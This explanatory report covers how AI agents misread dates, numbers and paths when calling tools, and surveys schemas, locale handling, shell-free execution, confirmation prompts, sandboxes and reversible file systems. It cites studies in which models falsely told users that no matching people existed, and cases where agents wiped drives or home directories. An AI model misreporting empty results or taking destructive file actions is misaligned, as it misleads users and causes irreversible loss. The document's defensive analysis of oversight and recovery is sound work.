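A tool's schema can require a particular format instead of accepting any text. For dates, the usual choices are ISO 8601, an international standard that puts the year first, and RFC 3339, a stricter version for internet software.

| Type of field | Example | Error it prevents | Error it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 3339 date | 2026-04-03 | the tool swaps day and month | the model swaps them first and writes 2026-03-04 |
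| JSON number | 1500 | the tool applies local separators | the model writes 1.500, which means 1.5 |
| Language tag | pt-BR | the model writes "Portuguese" or "português" | the model writes pt-PT |
| Fixed list | "verified" | the model writes a synonym or a translation | the model picks the wrong option |

Some services can force the model's output to match the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that blocks any token that would violate the schema, so a passenger count is always a number such as 2 and never the word "two". AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* lists dates and times among the supported formats. Neither service can check whether a valid date is the one the user meant.

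Declaring a format in a JSON Schema may have no effect unless the programmer turns on format checking. python-jsonschema's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the JSON Schema standard has long treated a declared format partly as information for readers. A validator may therefore accept 03/04/2026 in a date field.

The best evidence that typed fields help agents comes from fields that accept only a fixed list of terms. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, gave twelve models ordinary search tasks on live commercial services. One field took a person's department, and its description named only one of the 18 accepted terms. The models failed on all 88 attempts because they chose reasonable words that the service didn't use, and each time the service returned an empty result with no error. When the researchers put the full list into the schema and changed nothing else, the models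 failed on none of 89 attempts.

The models could not fix the problem themselves. In 94 longer runs that ended with an empty result, they tried another term 11 times and never found one that worked. In 41% of these runs, they told the user that no such people existed.

Punctuation alone could also cause a silent failure. One service required a comma in a range of company sizes, and a search for "51,200" returned 28,417 people. The more natural "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no size filter. The service had ignored the hyphenated range, and an agent would have no reason to suspect this.

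Across 27 vendors, all 111 faulty values that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. The first result is nearly true by definition, because 110 of the 111 errors came from a validator that enforces the schema. The validator belongs to Monid, a company the researchers are affiliated with.

A list of accepted values must also be complete. One car search described its condition field as "used or new" but accepted a third value for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models entered "used" in all 23 attempts, and the results looked plausible. Public standards seem safer than a service's own conventions. Every model wrote language codes such as "en" and "es" correctly, although the service had not documented them.

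Adding a list of allowed values takes one line of schema, but usually only the tool's publisher can do it. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 fields in public descriptions of web services and found that only 15.2% had any checkable rule. A harness can instead add its own layer between the model and the tool. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) describes a layer that converts dates and units, matches values to lists, and reports failures. But a language model does the converting, so it could misread a date like 03/04 just as the first model could.

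### One locale for the user and one for the machine

A harness can also specify which conventions the user follows. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, ChatGPT sends the servers behind its tools a language tag and an approximate location with a time zone. With the tag pt-BR, a payment server could read the bookkeeper's "1.500" as one thousand five hundred. The tag is less reliable when a Brazilian uses an English interface or pastes a figure from an American invoice.

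The model also needs the locale information. In Kaye's translation tests, spelling out the formatting rules helped more than naming the locale, so a harness should probably turn the locale tag into a rule such as "the day comes before the month".

Programs should exchange values in a standard form under one fixed locale, and use the user's locale only to interpret what the user typed and to display results. If the model writes "1500.00" as text and a .NET server parses it under Brazilian rules, the server ignores the period and pays 150,000 reais instead of 1,500.

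Setting LC_ALL to C makes shell commands use fixed formats, though some programs then stop recognizing accented letters. Many systems offer a variant, C.UTF-8, that mostly avoids this problem. Both settings are established practice in ordinary software, but no published test seems to show how much they help agents.

### Running programs without a shell

Batchelder explains in *Shell = Maybe* that a shell adds a layer of interpretation that is hard to reason about. A harness can avoid it by giving the operating system the program's name and a list of separate arguments. According to Python's documentation, which aldwinaldwin (2019) quotes in a bug report, all characters can then pass safely to the program. A tilde typed to sound friendly would reach the delete program as a literal file name, and the deletion would fail because no such file exists. Spaces and wildcards would also lose their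 special meaning.

This doesn't help if the model interprets the tilde as the home directory and writes out the full path. A program can also misread a value as one of its own options. The Git server had this flaw as well, until a December 2025 update. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* recommends avoiding the shell, but that alone would not fix this flaw, because Git itself interprets the options.

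Windows batch files are another exception. Albini (2024) announced in *CVE-2024-24576* that the standard library of the Rust programming language did not properly escape arguments when running these files. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-24576* attributes this to the complicated parsing rules of the Windows command prompt, which Rust has to use to run batch files.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, malformed quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive, and in another, a user lost their home directory because of an unescaped tilde. Passing arguments separately, rather than inside a shell command, would probably have prevented both, though nobody seems to have tested this remedy on agents. Its main drawback is lost flexibility, because agents use the shell for whatever their built-in tools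 can't do.

### What a confirmation should show

The bookkeeper's screen should show "Pay one thousand five hundred reais", and the London user's should show "Friday 3 April 2026". The displayed value must come from the program that will carry out the action, because the client can't determine how that program will parse the model's argument.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes an extension that makes this easier by letting a tool's server display its own panel inside the chat program. The chat program gives the panel the user's locale and time zone, so the server could show the amount as it has parsed it. In ChatGPT, however, if a call needs approval, the panel doesn't receive the call's values until the user has approved the call. A developer would therefore need two tools, one to prepare and display the payment and another to make exactly that payment after approval.

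The screen should also show invisible characters and list the folders of a Hebrew path in order. Current products usually show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. No published study seems to test whether writing amounts or dates in words helps people catch an agent's mistakes.

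### Whether people read the prompts

A common objection to frequent confirmation is that it makes people approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

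The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. But a misread amount is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, so users would probably catch even fewer misread amounts with ordinary prompts. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

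Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. These figures are consistent with the objection but don't prove it, because most commands are safe and people reject plans for many reasons.

An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published the comparison when it made that reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the result. The reviewer targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it may not block a payment to the intended print shop for the wrong amount.

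The evidence supports using fewer, better confirmation prompts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets agents read logs and edit project files freely but by default requires confirmation before every workflow submission. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described approving actions out of habit or fatigue, and the study suggests showing whether an action can be undone. For dates, a harness could ask only when both the day-first and month-first readings are possible.

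### Sandboxes and recoverable deletion

A sandbox limits the files and services that an agent's commands can reach. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of harmful cases reached beyond the project folder, where a sandbox could help. But sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as test suites and builds. Repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox then lead users to turn it off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

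Making changes reversible helps protect the files an agent is allowed to touch. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, at least some of the loss was permanent. The simplest protection is to move deleted files to a trash folder, though this takes up disk space. The researchers built a more thorough one, a file system called YoloFS. It holds back every change until the user accepts it, shows the agent which files each command altered, and lets the agent return to an earlier state.

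YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded in 99% and asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. YoloFS added little delay.

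These tests did not involve writing conventions. If a tilde expanded to the home directory, the long list of deleted files would probably alert the agent or the user. But if the agent deleted "report2" instead of "report２" (with a full-width 2), the list would have only one added line, and it would look as expected, like the three changes that Claude accepted.

A file system also can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes classifying agents' actions by whether they can be undone, which would show where confirmation matters most. Recovery has received little study. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes, and none reported how well recovery worked.

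### Internationalization testing

Software companies look for regional faults before they pay for translation. In pseudo-localization, a program replaces the interface text with an altered version that English speakers can still read. Microsoft recommends swapping letters for accented ones, replacing digits with circled digits, making the text about 40% longer, and marking both ends of each string to reveal missing text. A pseudo-locale formats dates and numbers in ways that break programmers' usual assumptions. Windows includes three, and Android Developers' *Test your app with pseudolocales* describes those built into Android.

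Running an agent's harness and tool servers under a pseudo-locale could reveal code that depends on the machine's locale settings. Altering the tool descriptions in the same way would be less useful. Models read circled letters and similar styling poorly, so a failure might be weak evidence of how they handle any real language.

Microsoft's checklist says data saved under one language should be readable under all the others. It recommends using neutral formats for dates and numbers, and testing with full-width digits and Turkish letters. It wrongly lists Cyrillic among the scripts without capital letters, so testers who need such a script can use Hebrew or Chinese instead.

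A similar test for agents checks that editing a file leaves the rest of it unchanged. The tester asks the agent to add one English line to a file that contains Chinese text and a curly apostrophe, then compares every other byte with the original. This would have exposed several of the faults in Cursor. The test should also cover a file in an older encoding and one that the agent creates, since some of Cursor's faults affected only one kind of file. Repeating shell tasks under American, German and Turkish locales would expose errors such as deleting the wrong backup. A simple program can check all these results without a model as judge.

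### A test with 50 pairs

A test of date formats could use 50 harmless tasks, such as adding appointments to a test calendar. Each task has two versions that differ only in how the date is written. In half the tasks, the conversation makes clear that the user is British, and the user writes "3 April 2026" in the original and "03/04/2026" in the changed version. The other half should have American users and month-first dates, because otherwise an agent that always read the first number as the day would get every date right. In every date, the day should be 12 or lower and differ from the month.

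The calendar should be real software on a test account. Li and colleagues point out that simulated tools follow their documentation, which doesn't mention values that the real service silently ignores. If the agent asks which date the user means, a scripted reply gives the date in words, and the tester records the question separately. A task counts as correct if the right date is in the calendar at the end.

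Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Changed version correct | Changed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original correct** | 35 | 10 |
| **Original wrong** | 2 | 3 |

The agent gets 45 of the originals right (90%) and 37 of the changed versions (74%). The 38 pairs with matching outcomes contribute nothing to this difference, which comes entirely from the other 12:

(10 − 2) / 50 = 16 percentage points

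If the format had no effect, each of those 12 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is:

2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² ≈ 0.039

This p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Anthropic's comparison of human and automated review can be interpreted the same way. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed.

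Running each original a second time would show how often the outcome changes when the input doesn't. Li and colleagues similarly sent each unaltered request twice. With the repeat, the plan needs 150 runs, which should be affordable, since their whole study cost less than $8 in service and model fees.

A test with 50 pairs can detect only a fairly large effect. Even if all the differing pairs went the same way, five would give a p-value of 0.063, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and six would give 0.031. The test would therefore miss a date format that caused errors in only two or three of the 50 tasks.
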